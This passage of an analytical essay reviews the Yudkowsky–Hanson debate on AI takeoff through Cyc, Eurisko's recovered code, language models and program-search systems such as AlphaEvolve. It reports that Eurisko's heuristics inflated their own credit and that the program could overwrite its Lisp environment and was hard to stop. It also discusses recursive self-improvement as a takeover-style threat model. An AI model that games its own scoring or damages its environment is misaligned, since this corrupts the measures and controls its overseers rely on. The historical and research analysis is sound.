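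A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that, if the content hypothesis is true, the threshold for Cyc to start learning by itself lies somewhere between 100,000 and a billion assertions, with each tenfold range equally likely. Passing 10 million assertions without reaching the threshold would rule out two of the four ranges. That outcome had a 50% chance under the content hypothesis and a 100% chance under a rival hypothesis that content alone is never enough. A reader who began with even odds between the two should now give the content hypothesis a 33% chance, falling to 20% if Cyc passed 100 million assertions with the same result. The evidence is therefore more than an iota but far from a refutation, and it is weaker if supporters can keep raising the top of the range.

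The calculation also assumes that Cyc had the right kind of content. After the debate, Hanson allowed that Cyc might not have enough yet, or that Lenat might have "sought the wrong content or format". If Lenat did, Cyc's failure is weak evidence about the importance of knowledge in general. But Hanson concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky if he blames the format, because the way a system represents its knowledge is part of its architecture. An enormous store of knowledge could then be useless until somebody found a better design for it.

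In his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky tried to state such disagreements more exactly. He asked what a system gains when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and described three possible answers. In the pessimistic one, problems get harder so quickly that w units of work return only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that to the original investment raises the return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

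Yudkowsky attributed the intermediate answer to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, AI would speed up the world economy gradually, because any single AI would do only a tiny fraction of the world's research. For the third answer, an explosion, Yudkowsky relied on his 2008 argument that human knowledge had compounded while the brain's design stayed fixed, whereas an AI could improve both its knowledge and its design.

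Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which curves history had already ruled out. For Cyc, this would have meant predicting how much faster it would learn with ten million assertions than with one million. Lenat had given dates and thresholds at which reading would overtake hand entry, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky turned their dispute about Cyc into such a prediction.

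## After the debate: attempts to check Eurisko's record

Nobody in the 2008 debate could read Eurisko's source code. Both sides relied on Lenat's papers and on journalists who got the story from him. George Johnson's 1984 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, quotes Lenat on how the Traveller fleets evolved. Much later, the journalist Cade Metz opened *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* with the Traveller tournament. Because most of the accounts trace back to Lenat, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

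### The proposal to rebuild it

In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer in Russia asked LessWrong members to write an open version of the program. He called it laughable that nobody had reproduced such an important result in almost thirty years. He wondered whether the result had been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues.

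The programmer had read Lenat and Brown's paper and could not tell what Eurisko's main loop looked like. Another member, Richard Kennaway, posted Lenat's three long papers from 1982 and 1983, but after a quick reading the programmer still could not have written the loop in pseudocode. He was a little unfair, since Lenat did describe the three nested loops in prose. But rebuilding the program would also require exact rules, such as how to combine several reasons for a task into one rating. A commenter who was rebuilding AM to work on chess found that Lenat's thesis gave enough detail for AM, but he had found nothing as precise about Eurisko. Even the thesis used informal pseudocode, which led to misunderstandings among AM's critics, according to *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* from Paraprogramming Dispatches.

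Other commenters doubted that Eurisko had worked as claimed. One suspected that it was a "mechanical Turk", like the chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. Another replied that Lenat, a newcomer, had won two years running against obsessive players, so the program must have done something. The sceptic asked how many of those players had used a computer at all. A third commenter suggested that Eurisko was an assistant that found possibilities, while Lenat recognized which were valuable.

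In October 2013 another LessWrong post discussed repeating the tournament win with publicly known techniques. A repeat would be a useful control, because if an ordinary search program can design an equally good fleet, Eurisko's win is evidence that Traveller was easy to exploit by computer, but little evidence about heuristics that rewrite themselves.

If Eurisko was mainly a fleet optimizer, both sides of the takeoff debate have a weaker case. Yudkowsky loses his best example of a recursive program, and the lesson Hanson takes from Lenat has much less authority, because Lenat drew it from watching that program. If Eurisko did improve itself, but only while Lenat chose among its products, then its feedback factor k without him was even lower than it seemed.

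### Whether rebuilding it was safe

Yudkowsky opposed the project. He was glad the code was unpublished and thought reimplementing it would not help humanity. He argued that a safe AI must modify itself precisely, which takes an exact theory of the intelligence doing the modifying, whereas Eurisko threw together whatever worked. He did not say that Eurisko itself was close to a FOOM, but he expected its approach to end in disaster if people followed it far enough, though he could not say how far that was.

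A commenter called rwallace thought the greater danger was that such fears would discourage people from working on ambitious software. A young researcher who would have learned something crucial from rebuilding Eurisko, rwallace suggested, might have gone to work on video games instead. Another member broke this into six steps, guessed a probability for each, and got about 1 in 50,000 for the whole scenario.

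They also disagreed about whether a program could check its own improvements. Rwallace argued that the main purpose of each version is to create the next one, so a full test of version 2 would require it to build version 3, which would have to build version 4, and so on. His opponent answered that version 1 could test version 2 on other problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. He added that if Lenat could tell when Eurisko was going wrong, a program could learn to do the same.

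That is plausible for some of what Lenat did in his morning reviews, such as deleting invalid heuristics. It is less plausible for his decisions to keep heuristics because he understood and liked them. His judgment was part of how the system worked, and no copy of the code can reproduce it unless someone can write down what he was looking for.

### Checking the tournament story

Outsiders can check the tournament better than anything else Lenat reported. In the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, a Traveller player named Pete gathered the surviving sources about 35 years later. A magazine for players had printed the 1981 fleet, but he was still looking for the 1982 one. Accounts also disagreed about whether the organizers had used special rules. He guessed that they used none in 1981 but probably did in 1982.

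*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a listing on another forum, gives 96 ships. This agrees with Lenat's 1983 paper and not with the 93 he had given a year earlier. The main line was 75 identical missile ships with armoured hulls made from asteroids, at about 13,030 million credits each:

75 × 13,030.385 million = 977,279 million credits

At that price they took up almost 98% of the trillion-credit budget, so the other 21 ships must have been cheap, as a tiny lifeboat would be. The listing fits Lenat's early description of slow, heavily armoured ships, but not the version Malcolm Gladwell popularized in 2009, a swarm of small ships with no defences.

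A document in Lenat's own files allows a second check. Doug Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted changes for the tournament's second year, and Lenat's copy is dated 4 February. Housman wrote that, contrary to many expectations, the "Rocks" had won rather than the wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers". He considered the nuclear missile the best weapon. But he was writing about a whole year of tournaments. If fleets of rocks also won events that Lenat did not enter, human players had found the same general idea without Eurisko.

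Lenat had a draft of the rule changes for the 1982 competition months in advance, although the final rules may have been different. According to LessWrong's wiki, however, the organizers changed the rules one week before the competition. This makes Eurisko's second win look like very fast adaptation, and so like good evidence that its general heuristics carried over.

Some critics go further and argue that a few of Lenat's stories could not have happened under the printed rules. For example, they say that ships could fire only at the enemy, so a damaged ship could not have sunk itself to keep the fleet fast. This objection is hard to judge while the exact 1982 rules remain uncertain. A blogger trying to get the basic facts straight wrote in *Note to Self* (2025) that the story was drifting into legend and folklore.

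Lenat's 1981 victory and the kind of fleet he used are therefore fairly well established. Any account of how much of the design came from heuristics that Eurisko had discovered, rather than from ordinary trial and error, still depends on his word.

### The recovered code

Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a Lisp programmer who goes by White_Flame was chatting online about how protective Lenat had become of his software. In his thesis, Lenat had been relaxed about it and told readers where on the university's computer to find AM: "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" White_Flame searched the web for the names of those files and found them in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's online archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's old files. The same user area held Eurisko and material on Traveller.

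White_Flame explained in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that earlier searches had missed the files because a password protected them until Lenat's death. When asked, Lenat had said that he had not kept a copy. The code was dense and often uncommented, and the Eurisko files were less clearly separated from the rest than AM's, but White_Flame thought the program might be complete.

Someone with the username seveno4 then got Eurisko to run "with almost no changes". This was possible because of Medley, a version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat had used. *The Medley Interlisp Revival* (Sengul 2024) reports that work on Medley ended in the 1990s and that a team including some of its original developers revived it in 2021. Seveno4's instructions for running Eurisko are to install Medley, compile and load one file, and type a command.

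The revival rules out the crudest form of the mechanical Turk theory, since a working program exists and starts without Lenat. It has shown much less about self-improvement. One person who wrote up a run noted that the program ran out of stack space, the memory that keeps track of unfinished procedures. A heuristic that endlessly triggers itself could cause such a crash, but the crash doesn't show that self-improvement had plateaued. Nobody has reported anything alarming from these runs, but this doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about what people might build after Eurisko.

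As of October 2026, no published run appears to track how many useful heuristics Eurisko finds over time. Work on an older program suggests why this is harder than getting the code to start. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, revived the Logic Theorist, a program from 1955–1956 that many people consider the first in AI. He wrote a new interpreter for its obsolete language and transcribed the code from a 1963 report, which gives a version rewritten for teaching. Anyone can check the Logic Theorist's output because it consists of proofs, but Eurisko's results can be checked only against a few counts that Lenat published.

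### What the files can settle

Anyone who reads the code can see which parts of the program the heuristics could edit and which parts Lenat's group had locked. The code should also contain the rules for raising and lowering a heuristic's worth, and the Traveller simulator, which a player could compare with the game's printed rules. Ritchie and Hanna had complained that nobody could tell whether AM's code matched its stated principles. People can now check the code of both AM and Eurisko.

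The files may also help divide the credit between Lenat and Eurisko. In his article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Johnson described a slot in each concept called My Creator. At first these slots all held Lenat's name, but as Eurisko played, more and more held the name of the heuristic that had made the concept. Counting the names would give only a rough measure of the program's share, because heuristics like H59 gave themselves credit for other discoveries. The count would also leave out everything Lenat had deleted.

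Those deletions are the main gap. A saved file contains the heuristics that existed on one day, and some of them may have survived Lenat's pruning of earlier runs. A new run from that file would benefit from his choices. A historian could compare files from different dates and see that a heuristic had disappeared, but could not tell without a log whether Lenat or Eurisko had removed it.

Other documents might narrow the gap. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) is a draft description of the system by Russell Greiner, Lenat's collaborator on RLL, written a few months before the first tournament. *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983) is a three-page report by someone other than Lenat, Barbara Hayes-Roth, from May 1983, about the time when a plateau might have begun to show. It is now among Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford, which also include a December 1975 printout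 of Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* that researchers could compare with the AM files from SAILDART.

No document can show what would have happened if Lenat had continued. He kept adding fields and heuristics and repairing faults, so Eurisko was still changing in 1983. A long run today would test one saved version working alone. Even if that version stalled, the 1980s project might have made further progress with Lenat's help.

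### What a reproduction would have to measure

Processor time is an unexpected difficulty because some of Eurisko's heuristics check how many seconds are available. Generalize-rare-predicate, for instance, needs at least ten. If a modern computer ran the program, say, a thousand times faster (an invented figure) than Lenat's machines did, the 1,300 hours behind the 1981 fleet would shrink to 78 minutes, but the program would do a thousand times as much work in ten seconds. It would start and abandon different tasks, so the run would no longer reproduce the original. An experimenter would have to scale all the time limits and should measure progress per task instead of per hour.

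The experimenter also needs to test the usefulness of heuristics from outside the program, because heuristics could inflate their own worth. The experimenter could run two copies of Eurisko, one with a new heuristic and one without it, on problems that neither has seen, and compare the results. Each comparison needs several runs, since chance affects what Eurisko tries.

The two runs of H13 are the obvious starting point for estimating k. Eurisko needed 500 tasks to find two promising versions in the first run and 75 in the second. If speed means promising versions per task, it rose to 6.7 times its original level (500 / 75), a gain of 5.7. For k to be 1, a third run would have to gain another 5.7, reaching 12.3 times the original speed, so it would have to find two promising versions in about 40 tasks. If it took 70 tasks, the speed would be 7.1 times the original, and k would be only about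 0.08.

Testing Lenat's influence would require a separate comparison of three groups of copies. The first group would run alone. In the second, a reviewer would delete and reward heuristics after a set number of tasks and record each decision. In the third, a simple automatic rule would make the same number of deletions. If the rule does as well as the reviewer, Lenat's morning reviews were mostly routine cleanup. If only the reviewed copies keep improving, much of Eurisko's progress depended on a person's judgment.

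Finally, the experimenter has to record how each run ends, because several different failures can look like a plateau from a distance.

| What happens | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The program runs out of memory or damages its own Lisp system | A technical fault; restore a saved copy and continue |
| The same few tasks keep returning | An infinite loop |
| The agenda for a topic becomes empty | The program has run out of things to try there, and may go on in another field |
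| New heuristics keep appearing, but none improves the results | A plateau in self-improvement |

An unattended run could damage the Lisp system. Lenat wrote that once Eurisko had discovered atoms, the indivisible items of Lisp, it could destroy its environment by overwriting data attached to them, and that it was hard to stop. The run would therefore need frequent backups and a rule, fixed in advance, for when to restore one. Otherwise the person restarting the program would be making the same kind of undocumented choices that Lenat made every morning.

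## Cyc's approach reconsidered after language models, 2020–2026

Lenat believed that a program could learn little from reading until people had entered a large stock of common sense by hand. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, have learned a good deal of common sense without that preparation. So Lenat was wrong that this knowledge had to be entered by hand, but he may still have been right that a lack of knowledge is what holds AI back.

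### How prediction teaches common sense

A developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. For any passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure slightly adjusts the network's billions of weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the network gave that token, so the penalty is 3 when p is 1/8 and 1 when p is 1/2.

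Common sense helps a network predict text, which lowers its penalty in training. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, used the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." If the next sentence has someone drying something with a towel, a network that associates heads with horses will predict it better than one that doesn't, so a network can learn that horses have heads without being told.

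Cyc's staff instead used sentences like this to find where a writer relied on the reader's common sense, and wrote down what the reader had to know. In this example, the reader would have to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalized the first fact to all animals, and added that a horse has only one head and keeps it for life.

| | Cyc | Language models |
|---|---|---|
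| Source | Specialists who examine their own common sense | Text that people wrote for other purposes |
| Amount | Tens of millions of assertions | Some fraction of the roughly ten trillion sentences on the internet |
| Format | Separate statements in logic | Numerical weights, with no separate entry for each fact |
| Typical error | A missing fact or exception | A fluent false statement |
| Main cost | About 2,000 person-years of skilled work | Computing power |

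The amounts in the table come from Lenat and Marcus. Ten trillion sentences is over 300,000 times Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions, but the comparison understates Cyc's knowledge because one assertion can replace many sentences. For example, Cyc's staff needed to record that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for each of the roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. They covered every pair with the single rule that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Yudkowsky had accused symbolic AI researchers of typing in individual sums because they did not understand addition, but in this case Cyc's staff did find the general rule.

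Lenat thought a program without common sense would misread the sentences it needed to learn from. Language models avoid this problem because they don't have to interpret a sentence correctly to learn something from it. A network with random weights can begin by learning which words are common and which occur together, and this helps it learn subtler patterns later. Lenat was right that learning builds on earlier learning, but people did not have to supply the initial knowledge.

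### Three readings

On one reading, Lenat was right about what AI needs to know but wrong about how it should get that knowledge. Wolfram came close to this view when he agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and then asked how to encode it. Marcus thought Lenat had been right to pursue common sense, though his method did not work, but he did not think language models had found the right method either. There would be strong reason to doubt this reading if a network trained only on games and abstract puzzles could handle everyday situations described to it as well as one trained on the internet.

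Another reading is that the missing piece was a general architecture for learning. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan fits this reading well, since he wanted people to solve the bounded problem of design and let the system acquire the content. In 2011 he suggested to Hanson that there might be a "master trick" for producing content, and predicting text is a good candidate. However, he had also mocked the idea of training neural networks without understanding how they work, which is roughly what language model developers did. This reading would lose support if a much older or cruder network did about as well with the same text and computing power.

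The third reading is that computing power and data deserve most of the credit. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, made the best-known case for it in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 2011, Hanson had similarly credited recent successes in AI partly to cheaper hardware. This reading would be weakened if design changes kept producing large gains with the same text and computing power.

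These readings are more compatible than they seem, because a shortage of any one ingredient can hold back a system that has plenty of the others. In 1984 nobody had trillions of sentences in digital form or a computer that could process them, so entering knowledge by hand may have been a reasonable choice even for someone who expected the method to become obsolete.

The comparison also depends on what counts as content. A language model's architecture is fairly short, and nearly everything else comes from training. Its skill at arguing or programming would count as content, as a million small improvements to a mind did for Hanson. But a supporter of the second reading can answer that Cyc also had a lot of content, and that content became this useful only after someone found a design that could absorb it from ordinary text.

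### The random-symbol test

The test that Yudkowsky used against Cyc replaces English names with random symbols, but language models work with arbitrary numbers from the start. Suppose that someone shuffles the token numbers, so that token i becomes π(i), and moves each token's entries in the network to match. The new predictions p′ are then related to the old ones by

p′(π(next token) given π(passage)) = p(next token given passage)

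Users would see the same text as before with a matching dictionary, and gibberish without one. The same is true of Cyc, so in this form the test can't distinguish Cyc from a language model, although their abilities are very different.

Yudkowsky also said that the lost names "don't grow back", and here the two may differ. Lenat and Marcus gave an example in which Cyc works out that a person who sees his daughter take her first step is probably smiling. One of its assumptions is that people love their children, or roughly:

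if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y

Without the names, "loves" could just as well mean "is older than". But the example also assumes that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant. This rules out "is older than", since people aren't generally happy about the achievements of everyone younger than them.

Each added statement leaves fewer ways to interpret the symbols. A language model has learned so many relations between words that there may be few ways to reassign its tokens and keep all the relations plausible. Someone with only the shuffled numbers could perhaps work out which words most of them stand for, much as codebreakers do. This is a matter of degree, and someone might recover part of Cyc's vocabulary the same way. The test is a good warning about programs with a handful of suggestive labels, but it becomes less informative as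 the number of relations grows. It also can't show whether a system can connect "apple" to the sight of an apple, which some newer models learn to do from images.

### Sixteen abilities and a hybrid

Marcus recalled that he and Lenat had written nearly 40,000 words of a paper they never finished. When Lenat became ill, Lenat wrote a shorter one, which Marcus helped to polish. It appeared on 31 July 2023, a month before Lenat's death. In it they complained that language models' answers are plausible but not necessarily correct, and they listed sixteen abilities that an AI needs before people can trust it where errors have serious consequences. This report added the grouping in the table.

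| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Deduction; induction; analogy; finding the best explanation; weighing arguments for and against |
| Handling complicated statements | Words like "every" and "some"; hopes, beliefs and possibilities; contexts; revising conclusions when new information arrives |
| Understanding itself and others | Explaining its answers; modelling what other people know; judging its own knowledge and methods |
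| Conduct | Explicit ethical principles |
| Practical needs | Speed; enough command of language and, for some jobs, of a body |
| Knowledge | Broad and deep knowledge of the world |

"Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. An AI that could reason well about quantifiers, words such as "every" and "a", would distinguish the two meanings without a separate rule for each sentence.

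Only the last row is about having knowledge, and most of the others are about using it. This is a little surprising in a paper by Lenat, who had claimed in 1991 that intelligence needs no undiscovered control structure. He and Marcus said that Cyc had engineering solutions for all sixteen, but admitted that Cyc was often too slow and that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough.

They proposed combining the two kinds of system in five ways. Cyc could check a language model's statements and reject false ones. It could generate millions or billions of true but obvious statements for models to learn from, since people rarely write such things down. A language model could translate English into Cyc's logical language, which would speed up adding knowledge to Cyc. Cyc could draw conclusions from a conversation, and the model would put them into good English. Finally, Cyc could look for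 a chain of reasoning to support what the model said and show the source of each step.

Lenat and Marcus reported one trial of the third proposal, in which they asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question about whether you had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right at first and amazed the Cyc team, but in it the date touched the object, "you" was missing, and several terms were wrong. Lenat and Marcus thought correcting such a draft might still be easier for Cyc than translating the English from scratch. They could also train the model on sentences with known translations, because Cyc could already turn its own assertions into passable English.

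Using Cyc as a checker runs into Lenat's old problem of coverage. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a model's statements are false and that Cyc's knowledge base covers a fifth of the true statements and a fifth of the false ones. If Cyc makes no mistakes, it removes 2 of the 10 false statements in every 100. That leaves 8 false statements among 98, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8.2%. To do much better, Cyc would need far more knowledge, which would probably have to come from text.

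### Evidence about common sense

Lenat and Marcus supported their criticism with a few examples. ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. These are single questions to models from early 2023, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate and are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

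Marcus wrote that a model may answer such a question correctly in one wording and not in another, or on one day and not the next. That makes a single score hard to interpret. If a model gets each wording of a question right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten of ten wordings right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Cyc gives the same answer whenever it interprets the question the same way, but it may have no answer if its staff forgot to enter a fact.

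The criticism continued after those early models. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) repeats the charge that language models are brittle, adds two abilities to the list of sixteen, and proposes a different reasoning system in place of Cyc, which it describes as proprietary and complex. Because Cyc is proprietary, outsiders can't easily try Lenat and Marcus's hybrid. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of it, and so no figures for how much Cyc's knowledge would add to a current model's.

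### A program search that starts with knowledge

Language models make it possible to test Lenat's diagnosis of Eurisko more directly. If Eurisko stalled because it had too little knowledge to propose good changes, a similar program should get further when the changes come from a source with a great deal of knowledge. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that can score any variant of it. The system puts some of the better programs found so far in a prompt and has a language model suggest changes. It then runs and scores the new programs and adds them to its database.

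Eurisko designed its fleets in much the same way. The main difference is that the changes now come from a language model's "world knowledge". Programs that evolve other programs had traditionally used handwritten rules to make changes, which *AlphaEvolve* notes are hard to design and may miss important features of a field.

The team tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. For many of these problems, it evolved heuristics for finding constructions instead of searching for the constructions directly. Each heuristic had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Some heuristics made large gains from a poor start, and later ones were good at making small refinements. Lenat had expected in 1980 that a program would need new heuristics in this way as its old ones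 stopped being useful.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that this had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the new method could need from 50 to 144. Davis also pointed out that the team had described only the 13 problems on which the system beat the record, and had not said how much human time or how many attempts the results took. Mathematicians had suggested most of those problems and advised on how to formulate them. This makes it hard to divide the credit between the people and the system, as it was when Lenat claimed 60% of the credit for Eurisko's tournament win.

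AlphaEvolve can revise the instructions in its own prompts, which is a little like Eurisko's work on its heuristics, but it does not retrain its language model as it searches. It tests Lenat's theory about where good changes come from, but is only to a small extent a case of recursive self-improvement.

### Weakening or removing the model

The AlphaEvolve team ran ablations on the matrix problem, removing or weakening one part of the system at a time to find out what it contributed. They ran each version three times. Performance fell when they replaced the mixture of large and small language models with a single small one, and when they left information about the problem out of the prompt. It also fell when they gave the models the same starting program every time, so that the models could not build on earlier results.

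In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner compared a cheap model with a stronger one inside AlphaEvolve. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls on one problem, and on a harder problem it did not find the most elaborate constructions.

A comparison with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, supports the same conclusion. FunSearch used fairly small models trained only on code and generated millions of candidate programs, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Davis called this improvement remarkable and unexpected. But much else had changed between the two systems, and a larger model differs from a small one in skill as well as knowledge. The version without information in the prompt is better evidence about content, because the models' abilities stayed the same.

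*EvoMO-SR* (2026) includes an ablation that removes the language model altogether. The system searches for formulas that fit a set of data, and normally a language model refines each formula while trying to keep its useful terms. In the ablation, the program instead replaced a randomly chosen part of the formula with another random piece. Over five runs on each of two data sets, the language model's changes gave more accurate formulas. The rest of the search loop stayed the same, so this is close to a direct test of Lenat's diagnosis. But both data sets describe oscillators, and the language model may have partly memorized suitable formulas from physics textbooks in its training data. Random replacement is also a weak baseline, because Eurisko chose its changes with heuristics.

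A fairer baseline would be a good set of handwritten rules. *ELMER* (2026) includes such a comparison, between a language model and a hand-designed system with eight kinds of edit. It also compares a model that writes its changes in plain language with one that writes them in code, with everything else the same. That would help separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of representation, which Lenat never managed to do.

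Other researchers have added knowledge instead of removing it. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports a task on which evolution alone raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 rounds. A new version that first searched the scientific literature for ideas did clearly better. However, it could also edit several files at once and had a separate program to fix errors, so the added knowledge may not explain all of the improvement. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) uses versions with progressively more geographical knowledge, from none, through general and specific hints, to a full search of reference material.

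These results also bear on the old dispute about representation. Eurisko's edits rarely worked until Lenat divided its heuristics into small slots, but language models edit whole pages of ordinary code. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) repeated the prompts behind 36 successful changes ten times each. For the typical change, all ten new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. It seems that an editor with enough knowledge of programming can do without Lenat's careful notation. Someone who favours representation can reply that the network has learned a good representation in its weights.

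Language models combine a powerful learning design with a vast store of content, so their success is weaker evidence for Lenat's view that content is the bottleneck than if adding facts alone had revived a stalled program. In an example with invented numbers, if language models had a 60% chance of succeeding when content was the bottleneck and a 40% chance when insight was, their success would move a reader from even odds to only 60% for content.

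The ablations do suggest that knowledge isn't sufficient. AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, even though its models had just as much knowledge. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), Assumpção and colleagues likewise found that no single component of their open system was enough.

### Runs that stall anyway

If lack of knowledge were the only thing that stopped Eurisko, a search with a modern language model should keep improving for a long time. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four systems that search this way, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 rounds. The typical run stopped improving after about 75 rounds on the mathematical tasks and about 50 on the programming tasks.

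The runs also wasted effort. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same program. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Eurisko had a similar weakness, since most of its first versions of H13 did nothing new, but it also wrote rules to stop itself from repeating certain bad edits. GEPA, one of the four modern systems, keeps lessons in plain English, but its runs showed the same repetition.

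Some runs stopped improving even though better programs could be found without any new idea. The researchers took 15 mathematical programs from the middle of a run and tuned them automatically, changing the numbers in each program but not its structure. After 24 trials each, 13 of the 15 matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

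Changes to such numbers were the most common kind of edit, but edits that improved efficiency or changed the program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score. Edits that brought in an outside library were the most likely to do so, with odds of improvement about 3.6 times as high. This would support Lenat's view, because a library is knowledge that other people have already worked out. However, there were only 104 of these edits, and this was the only category in which the automatic labels did not agree well with human ones.

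A model's knowledge could even narrow the search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a model that repeatedly edits a program steers it toward forms common in the model's training text. A program that needs an unusual form would then be harder to find, and giving the model more of the same knowledge might not help. To reduce the repetition, Pelleriti and colleagues suggest keeping a better record of what the search has already tried and discarded, which requires no new facts about the world.

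## The 2008 takeoff claims against later evidence, 2017–2026

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed the courses AI could take under his theory and some that it ruled out. People can check that list against what has happened since.

Yudkowsky considered three paths possible. The one that worried him most was a dull but very fast mind that improves itself until it gains insight. In the second, programmers with deep insight build an AI that can prove its changes to itself are safe. In the third, which is slower, programmers with partial insight build a mind that does a number of tasks well but can't handle modifying itself, let alone AI theory. Researchers then improve it, perhaps fairly smoothly, to average human ability. Yudkowsky assumed that this mind would already use a huge amount of hardware or would gain little from more, since otherwise a hundredfold increase might set off a FOOM. He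 thought this third path less likely and said that, if it happened, it would count against his view to some degree.

He ruled out these outcomes:

- An AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops.
- Researchers push an AI slightly beyond human ability, but it still gains no insight into its own workings and just keeps improving smoothly.
- Many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy speeds up together, with no single AI ahead of the rest.

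He attributed the last of these to Hanson, and warned that he might be misrepresenting him.

So far, language models have mostly followed the researcher-driven path. People design and train them, and the best ones need enormous amounts of hardware. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this counts mildly against him. The outcomes he ruled out are harder to check, because AI did not pass human level at a single moment. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI is already superhuman in games and parts of mathematics, while the most powerful models still fail in surprising ways at tasks people find easy.

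### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go without learning from any human games. After about three days of learning, it played better than people who had centuries of accumulated knowledge to draw on. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He understood Hanson's view to be that accumulated human knowledge would prevent such rapid gains.

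Yudkowsky expected people to reply that Go is a closed system, whereas the real world is full of facts that are hard to learn no matter how fast one thinks. He asked anyone who relied on this assumption to write it down, so that people could watch for evidence against it. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content.

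Hanson's reply is reasonable. AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as it needed under the exact rules of Go, and each game had a clear winner. Eurisko had a similar advantage in Traveller. But AlphaGo Zero's result still counts against a stronger version of the content view, that centuries of know-how are hard to replace even in a closed field.

A commenter on the post argued instead that AlphaGo Zero improved explosively within Go without recursive self-improvement. It generated its own training games but did not redesign how it learned from them. Eurisko revised some of its own methods but still stalled. A sudden jump in ability may therefore depend less on whether a program can rewrite itself than on whether it has a good supply of practice problems with reliable answers.

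Later systems relied more on data from people. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, is the most systematic attempt to score the two men's predictions. The reviewer used a single source, the collected debate of 2008 to 2013, and mostly chose claims that its participants had made more than once, to avoid picking only striking successes or failures. The reviewer then asked whether a believer in Yudkowsky or a believer in Hanson would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years.

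| Claim, in Yudkowsky's terms | Who did better | Reviewer's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Language models far surpass it and don't need its knowledge |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI has advanced and emulations seem as distant as ever, but both men were very unsure of the dates |
| AIs won't easily exchange content | Hanson | Most systems now have similar designs, and developers reuse trained networks |
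| Improvements to one AI won't help others much | Hanson | A better transformer, the network design behind most language models, also helps with speech and images |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress depended on rapid growth in computing power |
| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Undecided | AlphaGo Zero favours Yudkowsky and language models favour Hanson |

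The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that different weights could turn this into a tie or a clear win. But both verdicts on sharing depend heavily on AI designs having become more alike, so counting them as separate successes overstates Hanson's lead.

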